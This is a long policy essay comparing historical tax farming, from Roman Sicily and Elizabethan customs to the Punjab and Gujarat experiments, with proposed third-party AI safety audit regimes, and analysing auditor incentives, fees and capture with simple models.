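Their example is a bounty, and AI safety testing could use bounties too. Software companies already pay outsiders for each security bug they report, and a government could pay testers for each way they found past a model's safeguards. The old picture of the tax farmer fits this AI arrangement best, since the tester earns more by finding more. Judging by the American history, bounties would produce a flood of minor findings, and developers would treat testers as enemies. Schneier and Sanders describe something like this at the SEC, which received about 3,000 tips in 2012 and more than 50 a day by 2024, many of them of little use. They also ask whether a firm that discovered a violation might offer to drop the matter for a "kill fee". An AI tester could do the same with a dangerous flaw, and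 the public would then be funding bounties but getting the leniency of a hired auditor.

Paying testers for each flaw they find has one advantage over tax farming. A tester who claims to have extracted instructions for a weapon from a model can show the transcript, and someone else can repeat the test. False claims should therefore be easier to reject than a tax farmer's inflated demand on a merchant who kept poor records.

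A less obvious weakness appears when companies respond to the bounty. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) builds a mathematical model of the scheme that Hadfield and Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets*. Each private regulator chooses whether to spend 1 unit on good testing, and a regulator that doesn't catches nobody. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to take safety precautions. In the case that matters most, they behave safely if the regulator has invested in good testing and cut corners otherwise.

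Suppose the government pays a regulator 3 units for each company it oversees, and careful oversight costs the regulator 1. (The 3 is invented, and the 1 comes from the model.) If the government can't tell careful regulators from careless ones, a careless one keeps all 3 and a careful one keeps only 2. Now suppose the government pays the 3 as a bounty, only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. The careless regulator earns nothing. The careful one loses 1, because companies see that it is careful and behave safely, so it catches nobody.

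Bova and colleagues prefer to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The careful regulator would then keep 2 and the careless one would get nothing. The FRONTIER Act's threat to withdraw a careless IVO's licence works on a similar principle. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need strong monitoring capacity of its own to discover what the regulators had missed. They also assume in their model that companies can see how hard a regulator works, which is more plausible for a company that has just spent a month with its auditors than for one choosing a new firm.

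Licensing only a small group of certifiers would also resemble tax farming, because the state would be granting a valuable privilege to a few private firms. Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs. The FRONTIER Act sets no maximum, but few organisations may be able to qualify. If developers have to use one of these firms, the history of monopoly fees suggests that prices will be high, and that demands for the state to set them will follow. Prices set by the state would probably go out of date even sooner for AI tests than they did for the work of nineteenth-century clerks.

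High prices would not guarantee strict inspections. The FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to hire an IVO. If five IVOs shared six customers, an IVO that lost one might have to close, so it could overcharge its customers and still be afraid to offend them. The government would also be in a weak position, because withdrawing one IVO's licence might remove a fifth of the country's capacity to check frontier models.

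Certificates that carry a legal benefit come closest to the sale of public power. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies volunteering for verification to earn a trusted signal "and the legal clarity that comes with it". In Connecticut, the state gives certificates an advantage in court, and a private firm decides who receives one and collects the fee. As with a tax lease, the firm makes money from something only a government can supply. But its customers want what it sells, so the likely result is again the clerk's error, a certificate that is too easy to get.

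Reckless developers have the strongest incentive to buy a certificate. Suppose a certificate reduces a developer's expected damages by 40 per cent. A reckless developer facing $100 million in expected damages would save $40 million, while a careful one facing $10 million would save $4 million. The reckless developer could therefore offer ten times as much for the same certificate. The people it might injure would bear the cost but have no part in the transaction.

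Fathom proposes keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate, with the government setting the outcomes that certifiers must check. This would stop a certifier from rewriting the standard to please a customer, but it would help less against one that applied the standard loosely. The officer in Grand Rapids, for example, applied the Graduation Act loosely even though he did not write it and did make the speculators swear the oath.

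## Why did rulers hire private tax collectors?

Historians and economists have usually given one of three reasons: rulers needed loans, they wanted a steady income, or they found it too hard to monitor their own officials. Some evidence supports all three, but the first two explain less than they seem to.

### Loans from tax farmers

A king who paid officials to collect a tax had to wait for the money to come in, and in wartime he often needed it sooner. Borrowing it could be expensive. English and French monarchs often defaulted on their debts before 1688, and English monarchs typically paid 10 to 14 per cent interest in the first half of the seventeenth century (Priks 2005, *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France*). A tax farmer who paid the king before collecting the tax was in effect another lender. In Priks's model, a ruler whom lenders distrust lets the farmer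 make a large profit in return for immediate payment.

Coşgel and Miceli see a gap in this argument, because farmers had to borrow the money for their advances, quite possibly from people the king could have approached himself. One answer is that lenders trusted the farmers more, since a lender could sue a merchant who failed to pay but could do little to a king. The historian George Matthews, whom Priks quotes, wrote that France's Company of General Farms borrowed from people who "for good reasons, were reluctant to lend directly" to the king.

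Coşgel and Miceli's other objections are harder to answer. Many tax farmers paid in instalments, and some of their loans were small. Some governments leased out taxes while borrowing cheaply elsewhere, and others badly needed cheap loans but never leased out a tax. The Dutch Republic and the Spanish monarchy kept auctioning their taxes even though, according to Johnson and Koyama, both had other sources of credit.

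In Johnson and Koyama's model, a ruler does best by holding an auction if he needs no loans from his tax farmers, and by dealing with a syndicate if he does. A king who cheated one of many competing farmers could lease the tax to a rival, so a lone farmer would be foolish to lend him much. A syndicate could punish him by refusing to deal with him again, which made it safer for its members to lend. The need for credit therefore helps to explain why some rulers gave up auctions, but not why they had hired private collectors in the first place.

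### A steady income

Revenue from taxes on trade rose and fell with wars, epidemics and harvests. A tax farmer who owed the ruler a fixed rent took on this risk, at least on paper. Several historians have argued that rulers leased out their taxes to get a dependable income.

The argument works only if the ruler disliked risk more than the farmer did. Coşgel and Miceli think the opposite is at least as likely. A king drew on many taxes from many regions, so a bad year for wine in one province might be a good year for salt in another. A farmer with a single lease had no such protection. The king also took on the new risk that the farmer would fail to pay.

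Johnson and Koyama also see no reason to think that kings were more cautious than tax farmers. Kings who forgave rent after a disaster, as Charles II did for the London excise farmers, kept much of the risk anyway. The English Crown changed how it collected its main taxes in 1604, 1671 and 1683, and there is no sign that its attitude to risk changed in those years. Johnson and Koyama accept that risk is part of the explanation, but they object that it cannot explain why some rulers held auctions and others bargained with a syndicate.

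### Officials who cheated

Keeping salaried customs officers honest took a lot of work in Elizabethan London. *The Port and Trade of Early Elizabethan London* (London Record Society, 1972) describes a thorough reform of the port. In 1559 the Crown restricted most overseas cargoes to about 2,000 feet of quays on the north bank of the Thames. Under new orders in 1564, officers called waiters boarded each incoming ship and recorded the details of its cargo. A collector valued each merchant's goods and entered them in one book, and a controller entered them in another. The books had to agree, so an officer who wanted to steal usually needed accomplices.

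Some customs officers defrauded the Crown, either alone or with accomplices. In the 1560s an officer named William Bird cheated it of duties on cloth exports on a huge scale, then altered his accounts until nobody could read them. Another officer under suspicion sent an accomplice through a window of the Custom House to burn the evidence. Critics blamed low pay and the practice of selling posts at prices the buyers could hardly recover honestly.

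But some of these critics had interests of their own. George Needham, one of the most persistent in the 1580s, held the lease of one royal quay and offered to buy the lease of another. He proposed to curb smuggling by sending most of London's overseas trade through those two quays. The cross-checks also worked well enough to expose Bird.

Distance made supervision harder still. Priks reports that the journey from Paris to Lyon took three weeks in the sixteenth century, and that getting from Paris to the edges of France still took 10 to 16 days in 1765. England was smaller and had better roads, which Priks argues is one reason France kept its tax farmers longer. In his model, a ruler must either pay to stop officials stealing or auction the right to collect the tax for less than its full value. The ruler chooses whichever loss is smaller.

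Coşgel and Miceli agree that supervision mattered, but they criticise earlier writers for looking at little else.

### Three things a ruler could measure

In Coşgel and Miceli's model, supervision is only one of three things a ruler can pay for. They write the revenue from a tax as

R = f(e)B

Here B is the tax base, such as the goods that merchants bring into a port, and e is the collector's effort, measured in money. The function f converts effort into revenue. More effort always brings in more revenue, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, perhaps because the collector visits the easiest merchants first. At first, neither the state nor the collector knows the size of the base, though both know how likely each size is. The state cannot see how hard the collector works.

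The state can pay to learn one of three things:

- It can measure the base before collection starts, at a fixed cost m, and charge the collector a rent that depends on the result.
- It can count the receipts afterwards, at a fixed cost k, and divide them with the collector.
- It can supervise the collector's effort, at a cost of s for each unit, and pay him a wage.

It picks whichever leaves it with the most money.

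For example, suppose f(e) = 2√e and the base is 10 or 20 with equal probability. The collector does not mind risk and has no other job available, so he accepts any contract that, on average, pays at least the cost of his effort.

Suppose first that the state measures the base and charges a rent. The collector now knows the base too. He works until one more unit of effort would bring in only one more unit of revenue, which happens when e = B². If the base is 10, he puts in effort worth 100 and collects 200, leaving a surplus of 100. If the base is 20, he puts in 400 and collects 800, leaving 400. The state sets the rent equal to the surplus, so it receives 250 on average and keeps 250 − m.

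Under a share contract, the collector chooses his effort before anyone knows the base. He plans for the average base of 15 and puts in effort worth 225. He then collects 300 or 600, an average of 450, so the average surplus is 225. The state keeps 225 − k.

Under a wage contract, the state tells the collector how hard to work. Each unit of effort costs the state 1 in wages and s in supervision, so it asks for less effort than the collector would have chosen for himself. The best amount for the state is 225/(1+s)², which brings in 450/(1+s) on average. Half of that goes to wages and supervision, and the state keeps the other half, 225/(1+s). When s is 0.25, the collector's effort is 144 and he collects 360 on average. The state pays him 144, spends 36 on supervisors and keeps 180.

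The table compares the contracts when it costs 40 to measure the base and 30 to count the receipts.

| What the state measures | Contract | What the state keeps | If s = 0.25 | If s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax base | Fixed rent | 250 − m | 210 | 210 |
| Receipts | Share | 225 − k | 195 | 195 |
| Effort | Wage | 225/(1+s) | 180 | about 214 |

The state does best with a tax farmer when supervision is expensive. When supervision costs less than about 7 per cent of the value of the collector's effort, the state does better with an official paid a wage. This result does not depend on the ruler's debts or fear of a bad year.

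The rent contract brings in more before costs because the collector knows when extra effort is worthwhile. If the base were always 15, the collector would have nothing to learn, and the rent would average 225. If it were equally likely to be 5 or 25, the average base would still be 15, but the rent would average 325. Leases therefore suit taxes whose base varies a lot, as long as the base does not also become much harder to measure.

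Coşgel and Miceli use this result to explain why governments leased out customs duties more often than excises, since foreign trade was more volatile than domestic trade. They also use it to explain the spread of tax farming in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, a period of inflation, population growth and political turmoil. Uncertainty encourages leasing in this account too, but because the ruler wants a collector who responds to changes in trade, whether or not he also wants protection from them.

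The share contract is the weakest part of the model. If the collector does not mind risk, the best share contract lets him keep all the receipts in return for a flat payment of 225. That looks like an ordinary lease, and it is hard to see why the state would spend 30 counting receipts that do not affect its income. Without the count, it would keep the full 225 and do better than under any contract in the table.

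The state might still have to count the collector's takings in bad years. If the tax base turned out to be 10, the collector would take in 300, having spent 225 on effort, and would still owe 225. A collector facing a loss of 150 might not pay, and the state would want to know whether he could. *The Transition from Tax farming to Public Tax Collection* (Jaaidane, 2019) models a ruler who inspects the farmer's takings only when the farmer fails to pay the rent, and then seizes everything he has collected. The English Treasury was gentler in 1667, but it too began counting when farmers claimed losses.

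If the collector fears risk, the best contract splits the receipts between him and the state. He then has less reason to work hard, and the state earns less than the model's 225 − k.

### Letting the bidders do the measuring

A ruler who auctioned the right to collect a tax left the bidders to estimate the tax base, and a local merchant might know a port's trade better than any official. If enough bidders competed, the ruler would receive as much as if he had measured the base himself.

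Bidders needed information to decide how much to offer. Customs houses and salt mines kept accounts, while blacksmiths and small shops often did not, and Coşgel and Miceli argue that this is why governments were more likely to lease out the taxes on large enterprises. Crops raised a different problem, because a state that wanted a share of a tax paid in produce would have had to value goods of every size and ripeness, often measured in local units.

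Coşgel and Miceli likewise argue that Prussia chose its unusual share contracts, which paid excise collectors a share of the receipts, because it could count those receipts cheaply. Edgar Kiser and Joachim Schneider had argued that Prussia could use such contracts because it supervised its officials well. Coşgel and Miceli reply that other states with fairly strong bureaucracies did not use share contracts, and that Prussia did not use them for other taxes in its cities.

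That may be right, but they give no figures for the cost of counting. Historians can seldom observe the three costs, so they can easily use them to explain almost any contract after the event. The Ottoman poll tax on religious minorities is a fairer test. Officials knew roughly how many people had to pay, and the number changed little, so all three contracts should have worked about equally well. The Ottomans did use all three almost interchangeably.

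The model also leaves out the supervisors' own honesty. Coşgel and Miceli acknowledge that somebody would have to watch the supervisors, and somebody else would have to watch those watchers. They set the problem aside because supervisors usually drew a fixed salary, whatever contract the collector had. The example of William Bird suggests that a salary did not always ensure honesty.

### Elizabeth I's customs farms

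England under Elizabeth I allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same man collected the same kind of tax under both systems. Thomas Smythe took charge of the duties on London's imports under Queen Mary and kept the post for the first eleven years of Elizabeth's reign. In 1567 he was accused of issuing private warrants that cost the queen about £6,000. According to Wadmore's *Thomas Smythe, of Westhanger, commonly called Customer Smythe*, he escaped prison only because his friend William Cecil, the future Lord Burghley, persuaded her that Smythe was more likely to repay the money if he stayed free.

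Three years later she leased the duties to him. Smythe first gave Cecil a detailed account of what he had collected on foreign goods in London, Sandwich and Chichester. It came to just over £150,000 in eleven years, or about £13,700 a year. He based his offer on the yearly average and added a single payment of £5,000. The Crown therefore relied on the bidder's own books to estimate the tax, and Smythe was better placed than anyone to know how much had gone uncollected while he was an official.

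A new lease in 1572 covered five ports and raised the rent to £20,000 a year. It also set a penalty of £6,000 if Smythe paid royal officers to conceal duties. Because his rent was fixed, Smythe would lose nothing under the current lease if the Crown learned how much he was making. His motive for concealing duties would presumably have been to keep the rent down in the next lease, since high takings would give the Crown a good reason to raise it.

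Johnson and Koyama report that historians agree Elizabeth got more from these farms than she ever had from direct collection. British History Online's *Queen Elizabeth* summarises a government paper of June 1591 on London's import subsidies, the main duties on incoming goods. They averaged £11,599 a year while Smythe was a collector, and £30,263 when he held them as a farmer between about 1584 and 1588. These appear to be his takings and not the rent he paid the queen, because the same paper puts his own gain from the last lease at £16,119.

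The circumstances fit the model well. Customs officers were hard to supervise, Smythe already knew the tax base, and the base was extremely volatile. In November 1563 the government of the Low Countries closed Antwerp, London's most important market, to English merchants for just over a year. According to the London Record Society, the official value of London's imports was £147,483 in 1563–64 and £324,674 the year after, a slightly bigger proportional change than the one from 10 to 20 in the worked example.

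The need to borrow explains less well why Elizabeth hired private tax collectors. She welcomed Smythe's £5,000, but she limited her spending and sold land when she needed money. Heavy borrowing from the customs farmers began only under her successor, James I.

The same embargo also weakens the case for the farms, because it held down imports while Smythe was an official. Another began at the end of 1568. By the 1580s London's merchants had opened new routes to the Mediterranean and expanded their trade with Germany and the Baltic. Some of the rise from £11,599 to £30,263 must have come from growing trade, and the figures do not show how much Smythe's greater effort added.

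The queen then took the customs back. The 1591 paper compares two years of direct collection under an alderman named Billingsley with Smythe's farm between about 1576 and 1583. Import duties in London and four other ports averaged £35,823 a year under Billingsley and £25,486 under Smythe. The paper was written to show how much the queen had lost through Smythe's "practices", and the choice of years helped make that case. In Smythe's final years as farmer, the subsidies in London alone had reached £30,263, so his receipts were probably much closer to Billingsley's by the end than the comparison implies. The figures also leave out the cost of Billingsley's staff.

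Even so, direct collection no longer raised less revenue than the farm. One possible reason is that the Crown now had eighteen years of Smythe's accounts, which made it easier to tell when a salaried collector was bringing in too little.

So the contract a ruler chose depended heavily on what he could measure. Jaaidane reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which tax farming suits a state that cannot observe its revenue and paid officials suit a state with reliable accounts. In AI safety, nobody can yet measure the nearest equivalents of R, B and e well. R would be the harm that an audit prevents, B would be the danger an AI model poses before anyone checks it, and e would be the care the auditor takes.

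## Did tax farmers take too much?

Tax farming could hurt taxpayers, who might have to pay more than they owed, and the treasury, which might lease a tax for less than it was worth. A remedy for one loss could make the other worse. If every bidder at an auction expects to collect 20 more than taxpayers owe, each can afford to bid 20 more, and competition passes most of the overcharge on to the treasury. A high price for a lease could therefore reflect healthy competition or the winner's plan to overcharge.

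### Sicily under Verres

The most detailed ancient account of extraction comes from Cicero, who prosecuted Gaius Verres for extortion in 70 BC. Verres had governed Sicily for three years. He went into exile before the trial was over, and Cicero published his speech about the grain tax without delivering it. Sicilian growers owed Rome a tenth of their harvest under an old local code, and the governor auctioned the right to collect it in each district.

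According to Cicero's *In C. Verrem* (1903 translation), Verres changed the rules by ordering growers to pay whatever amount the collector declared. A collector who took too much was liable for eightfold damages, but the grower first had to leave his farm work and sue.

A later translation of the same speech, Cicero's *In Verrem 2.3* (1928), gives the figures for the district of Leontini. The tax farmer had bought the tithe for 216,000 modii of wheat (a modius was roughly nine litres). He made the growers agree to pay 540,000, plus a 6 per cent surcharge of 32,400. For every 100 modii that went to Rome, he kept about 165, before his costs. The growers also had to pay fees in cash.

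Many growers gave up farming. In the four districts for which Cicero gives official returns, the number of growers fell from 773 to 318 by Verres's third year. Cicero chose those districts and wanted a conviction, so they may have been the worst affected. His best witness is Lucius Metellus, the next governor, who was Verres's friend and discouraged others from testifying against him. Yet he wrote to the consuls about the "scarcity of the farmers", and said he had urged the remaining farmers to sow as much as they could.

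Cicero expected Verres to reply that he had sold the tithes for a high price. He compared Verres to an estate manager who sells the timber, the roof and the livestock, and sends the delighted owner twice the usual income. He pointed out that an earlier governor, Gaius Norbanus, had sold the tithes for as much under the old code. If so, Rome did not need the abuses to get a good price. The collectors could overcharge because Verres had removed the limits on them, and they openly said that Verres was their partner.

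It is harder to say how common such partnerships were. Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller argue that governors across the late Republic often plundered their provinces together with the tax farmers. Rome paid governors no salary, and without a census it had no independent record of what a province ought to pay. *The Perils of Privatization* (Kiser and Kane, 2007) puts more of the blame on the Senate, whose members moved between supervising tax farmers and working with them, and invested in their companies. These investments were illegal, so senators kept their shares unregistered (HuffPost, 2010).

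Cicero was less hostile to tax farmers in private. His brother Quintus governed Asia, a rich province in what is now western Turkey, and in a letter translated by Roman Letters, Cicero called them the one real difficulty of the post. Opposing them would offend a class of men to whom the brothers owed a great deal politically, but giving way on everything would ruin the provincials. Cicero mentioned that the companies had taken on their contracts at a loss. A tax farmer who overbid had a strong reason to overcharge taxpayers, because he could not recover his money by collecting only what they owed.

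Tax farmers were not always the worst offenders, however. In his letter to Quintus, Cicero recalls that the people of Caunus, who paid tribute to the island of Rhodes, had begged the Senate to let them pay Rome instead. When Cicero governed a province himself, around 50 BC, he found that local magistrates had been stealing from their own towns for ten years. Boasting about his administration to his friend Atticus, he wrote that the magistrates confessed and returned the money. The towns, which had paid the tax farmers nothing in the current five-year period, then paid their arrears from the previous one, according to Cicero.

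### The French salt tax

French complaints centred on salt. In the most heavily taxed provinces, the Company of General Farms had a monopoly on selling it, and each household had to buy a minimum amount. Adam Smith explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the authorities presumed anyone who bought less was buying from a smuggler. The high price made smuggling tempting, and the company employed armed guards to prevent it. Smith wrote that smuggling salt and tobacco sent several hundred people to the galleys every year, and a considerable number to the gallows.

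Most of this was legal. The king's laws set the tax, the compulsory purchases and the penalties, so a guard who arrested a smuggler was not taking more than the law allowed. Royal officials selling salt at the same price would have faced smugglers too.

Smith thought tax farmers nonetheless made the laws harsher. They "never find the laws too severe", he wrote, because a farmer would hardly suffer if every taxpayer went bankrupt the day after his lease expired, while even a bad king needed his subjects to be able to pay next year. Cicero's story about the estate manager makes a similar point. The argument is weaker for the General Farms of Smith's time, since the company kept renewing its lease and so had some interest in the taxpayers' future.

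### What the treasury lost

Smith also argued that a government could hire the same clerks and guards as a tax farmer, supervise them itself and keep the farmer's profit for the treasury. He called that profit "almost always exorbitant" and did not expect auctions to reduce it, because only a few people had enough money or credit to take on a large tax farm. They would do better to become partners and offer a low rent than to bid against each other.

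White (2001), in *France's Slow Transition from Privatized to Government-Administered Tax Collection*, reached a similar verdict on the largest French farm. White concluded that its members' high returns cost the Crown significant revenue as the Crown headed into the fiscal crisis of the late eighteenth century.

The usual reply is that the farmers earned some of this profit by lending to the king and accepting the risk of a bad year. Smith conceded that a farmer's profit had to reflect the money he advanced, the risk he ran, and his trouble and skill. The dispute is about how much profit was left after paying for these services.

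Suppose a syndicate lends the king 100 for a year without interest and makes a profit of 15 on its lease. If other lenders would have charged him 12 in interest, replacing the syndicate with officials would save him only 3. He would also have to bear the losses of a bad year himself, and avoiding that risk might be worth 2 to him. He would then gain only 1 by replacing the syndicate, even though its profit is 15.

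If the syndicate also charges 6 per cent interest, the loan saves the king only 6 compared with borrowing elsewhere, so it explains much less of the profit. The allowance for risk should also be smaller if the king, like Charles II, forgives rent after a disaster. White acknowledges that the French farmers both lent money and bore risk, but still counts the arrangement as costly.

### Shares of fines in the United States

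American customs officers had no leases, but for part of the nineteenth century they too had a financial interest in what they collected. In the early republic, according to the Cato Institute's review of Parrillo's book, they enforced the law mildly, and merchants complied "willingly if loosely". Congress later raised tariffs and gave the officers a bigger incentive to look for violations through a share of the penalties, known as a moiety. Revenue rose, but merchants stopped trusting the officers, and importing became what the review calls a "cat and mouse" game of evasion.

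The Sanborn contracts hurt the treasury more than the taxpayers, who already owed the money they paid. In 1872 Congress allowed the Treasury Department to hire private individuals to track down unpaid taxes. One of them, John D. Sanborn, had contracts that let him keep half of what he recovered. He brought in about $427,000 and kept about $213,000. A House committee investigated in 1874 and concluded that the government's own revenue officers should have collected much of the money in the ordinary course of their work. The government therefore got little in return for the half it gave Sanborn.

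Congress repealed the law that had allowed the contracts. In the same year it passed the Anti-Moiety Act, which ended the customs officers' shares in fines.

### The experiment in Punjab

None of these cases shows clearly what would have happened if the collectors had been paid differently. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. An inspector, a clerk and a constable collect the urban property tax in each of the province's 482 tax districts. Starting in 2011, the researchers held public lotteries to select 218 districts whose staff would receive bonuses on top of their salaries. The rest served as a comparison group.

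They tried three kinds of bonus for two years:

- Under the first, each team shared 20 to 40 per cent of everything it collected above a target based on the district's past revenue.
- The second used the same formula, but raised or lowered the bonus according to how satisfied taxpayers were and how accurate their assessments were.
- The third let a committee of senior officials rank the teams on a wider range of criteria.

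Many of the collectors doubled their pay or more. Over the two years, revenue grew by about 41 per cent in the districts with bonuses and by about 28 per cent in the others. The simplest bonus, which paid purely on revenue, worked best. By the second year, districts using it were collecting about 16 per cent more in current taxes than the comparison group, against 8 per cent under the second scheme and a statistically insignificant 4 per cent under the third. The government recovered the cost of the revenue bonuses and made a further 35 to 51 per cent.

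The extra revenue came mostly from a small number of valuable properties that the inspectors added to the tax register or revalued, not from overcharging taxpayers, who were about as satisfied as before. More than half of the newly registered properties were built before 2011, and the inspectors had probably known about many of them. The researchers' own surveyors found that the new assessments were about right on average, whereas a typical property in the province was taxed too lightly.

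Most owners paid no more tax, but bribes got larger. In districts with bonuses, owners estimated that the usual bribe for a property like theirs was about 594 rupees ($6) higher, an increase of roughly a third, and said that people paid bribes more often. The researchers asked about similar properties because few owners in a pilot survey had been willing to discuss their own bribes. The answers are therefore more reliable for the change in bribes than for their exact size.

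Khan and colleagues explain both results with a bargaining model. Suppose an owner owes 1,000 rupees and the inspector can reduce the bill to nothing. Avoiding the risk and discomfort of cheating is worth 300 rupees to the owner, so he would pay a bribe of up to 700. It is worth 200 to the inspector, who would accept any bribe above that. If they split the difference, the bribe is 450.

Now the government offers the inspector 30 per cent of the tax. By letting the owner off he gives up 300, so he needs at least 500 to make it worth his while. The two still have a deal, but the bribe rises to 600. A more nervous owner, to whom cheating costs 600, would pay no more than 400. He used to pay a bribe of 300, but the inspector will no longer accept anything he is prepared to offer, so he pays his tax in full. (These figures are invented.)

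In general, the owner and the inspector collude when r + α + β is less than 1. Here r is the inspector's share of the tax, and α and β are the owner's and the inspector's costs of cheating, as fractions of the tax evaded. A true tax farmer keeps every extra rupee, so his r is 1 and he has no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the tax. But his clerks may still be open to bribes if they earn a fixed wage.

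The model leaves out overcharging, which seemed to be uncommon in Punjab but is the main danger when the collector keeps everything. The collectors in the experiment were also civil servants with secure salaries who hadn't bid for the job or risked a loss. The results show that giving collectors a stake in the revenue can help the treasury while also raising the price of corruption. They are much less informative about a man like Verres's chief collector, Apronius, who could demand whatever amount he chose and had the governor's support.

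### Could AI auditors overcharge developers?

The most likely way for an AI auditor to take too much is to charge high fees for an audit that the law requires and few firms can carry out. The Illinois law does not limit those fees, but its penalties give some idea of how high they could go. A developer that thought only about money would not pay much more for an audit than the fine it avoided, which is at most $3 million even for a repeated violation. In practice, it would also worry about bad publicity. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties for refusing an assessment would let an IVO with no competitors ask for far more.

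Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger public companies to buy a similar service. They must pay an independent auditor to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. Smaller and newer companies are exempt. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median rise in audit fees in the year they lost it was $219,000, or 13 per cent (GAO, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, and they levelled off afterwards.

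The increase was much steeper when the rules were new. In a study that GAO cites, fees rose by more than 50 per cent for companies that became subject to the requirement between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 per cent for companies already covered. In 2007 the auditors' regulator dropped some procedures it considered unnecessary. AI audits may likewise cost more at first, while auditors and developers are still working out what an audit needs to include.

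A higher fee can reflect more work rather than extraction. GAO explains that auditors had to plan more, test more controls and review more of their own work, but it is harder to tell whether all the additional work was useful. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours its auditor spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The company had not grown nearly as fast. The committee member blamed the regulator's demands, but the regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. Perhaps the auditors did more work to be safe in the regulator's inspections, knowing that the client would pay.

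AI auditors could expand their work for the same reason. An IVO that might lose its licence for missing a danger would want to run more tests, at the developer's expense. Some would be worth the money, since a missed danger could be catastrophic. But neither the developer nor the government could easily tell a necessary test from one that mainly protected the auditor or increased its bill.

Auditors who check more procedures do not always catch more of what matters. "Compliance is not the same as accuracy," Professor Cunningham told a congressional hearing, Thomson Reuters reported. A company with good controls can still publish false accounts. One study in GAO's review found that auditors had initially approved the internal controls of 66 per cent of the companies it examined, all of which later had to correct their accounts. Audits of an AI developer's written framework have the same weakness.

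### Small developers

Compulsory audits cost small companies the most relative to their size, because part of the cost is fixed. Early GAO figures reported by Fox News showed that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Arcutis, a drug company founded in 2016, had spent $11 million complying with section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by the time its chief executive spoke at a hearing, and its auditor had raised its fees by 24 per cent in the previous year. Research described in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025) suggests that the requirement may also reduce innovation at young firms of any size.

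Exempting small companies saves them money that they can spend on research, but GAO found evidence that investors trust these companies' accounts less and may demand a higher return.

Most existing estimates of the cost of AI audits are for much simpler systems. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected outside verification of a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to cost between €3,000 and €7,500. That range is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a whole frontier developer, because the auditor would have to examine security, staff decisions and the testing of several models.

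Even so, the companies covered by the new laws could probably afford it. If an audit cost $3 million a year, what the company in GAO's example paid, it would take at most 0.6 per cent of the revenue of a developer covered by the Illinois law. For a developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for compliance audits, three years of audits would cost $9 million, or 0.9 per cent of the $1 billion it had spent on AI.

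Small developers are more likely to bear the cost indirectly. No law requires them to buy a frontier audit, but large customers or insurers might start to ask for one. A recognised audit will also count as evidence in a California lawsuit. A large company could present one that it had bought as a routine expense, while a start-up with an equally safe product might have none.

The results from Punjab suggest another way auditors could charge too much. The bonuses raised the price of a bribe because an inspector who let an owner off lost bonus money. Similarly, a dishonest IVO would want more money for being lenient if it risked losing its licence. A developer that feared a suspension order would also be willing to pay more. The ban on payment by results would rule out an open bargain, but the developer could still offer a generous fee for next year's assessment.

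## Does an inspector go easy on the firm that pays?

Suppose an AI auditor discovers that a developer skipped a promised safety test. If the auditor reports this, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will hire someone else next year, and the auditor will lose future fees worth $500,000. If it plays the problem down, it keeps the client but runs a 10 per cent risk that somebody will find out and that it will have to pay a penalty of $1 million. (These figures are invented.)

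On average, honesty costs the auditor $250,000 and dishonesty costs it $100,000. An auditor that cared only about money would shade its report and be $150,000 better off. In general, shading pays when

pF > qD

Here p is the chance that an honest report loses the client, F is the value of the client's future fees, q is the chance of discovery and D is the penalty. To make honesty more profitable in this example, the government would have to raise the chance of discovery above 25 per cent or the penalty above $2.5 million. Banning payment by results would not change the temptation to report dishonestly, because this year's fee is not in the formula.

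If a public authority picked the auditor at random each year, the developer could no longer punish an honest report by hiring someone else. The auditor's chance of losing the client through honesty, p, would fall to zero, and so would its expected loss of $250,000. Shading the report would still cost the auditor $100,000 on average and would gain it nothing. The developer could offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed $100,000.

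Random assignment does less to make an auditor work hard. Suppose a thorough audit costs $150,000 more than a superficial one, and an auditor that cuts corners has a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the auditor gains by cutting corners. Somebody has to check its work often enough to change that. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent, the expected penalty would be $200,000 and the thorough audit would be cheaper.

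Auditors may be biased without calculating this way. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors have argued that people cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If the bias is unconscious, changing the incentives might have little effect. An experiment in India tested this.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

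The rules were strict on paper. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. A factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

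*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the pollution audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and the factories had asked the court to scrap the audits because the regulator never followed them up.

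The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
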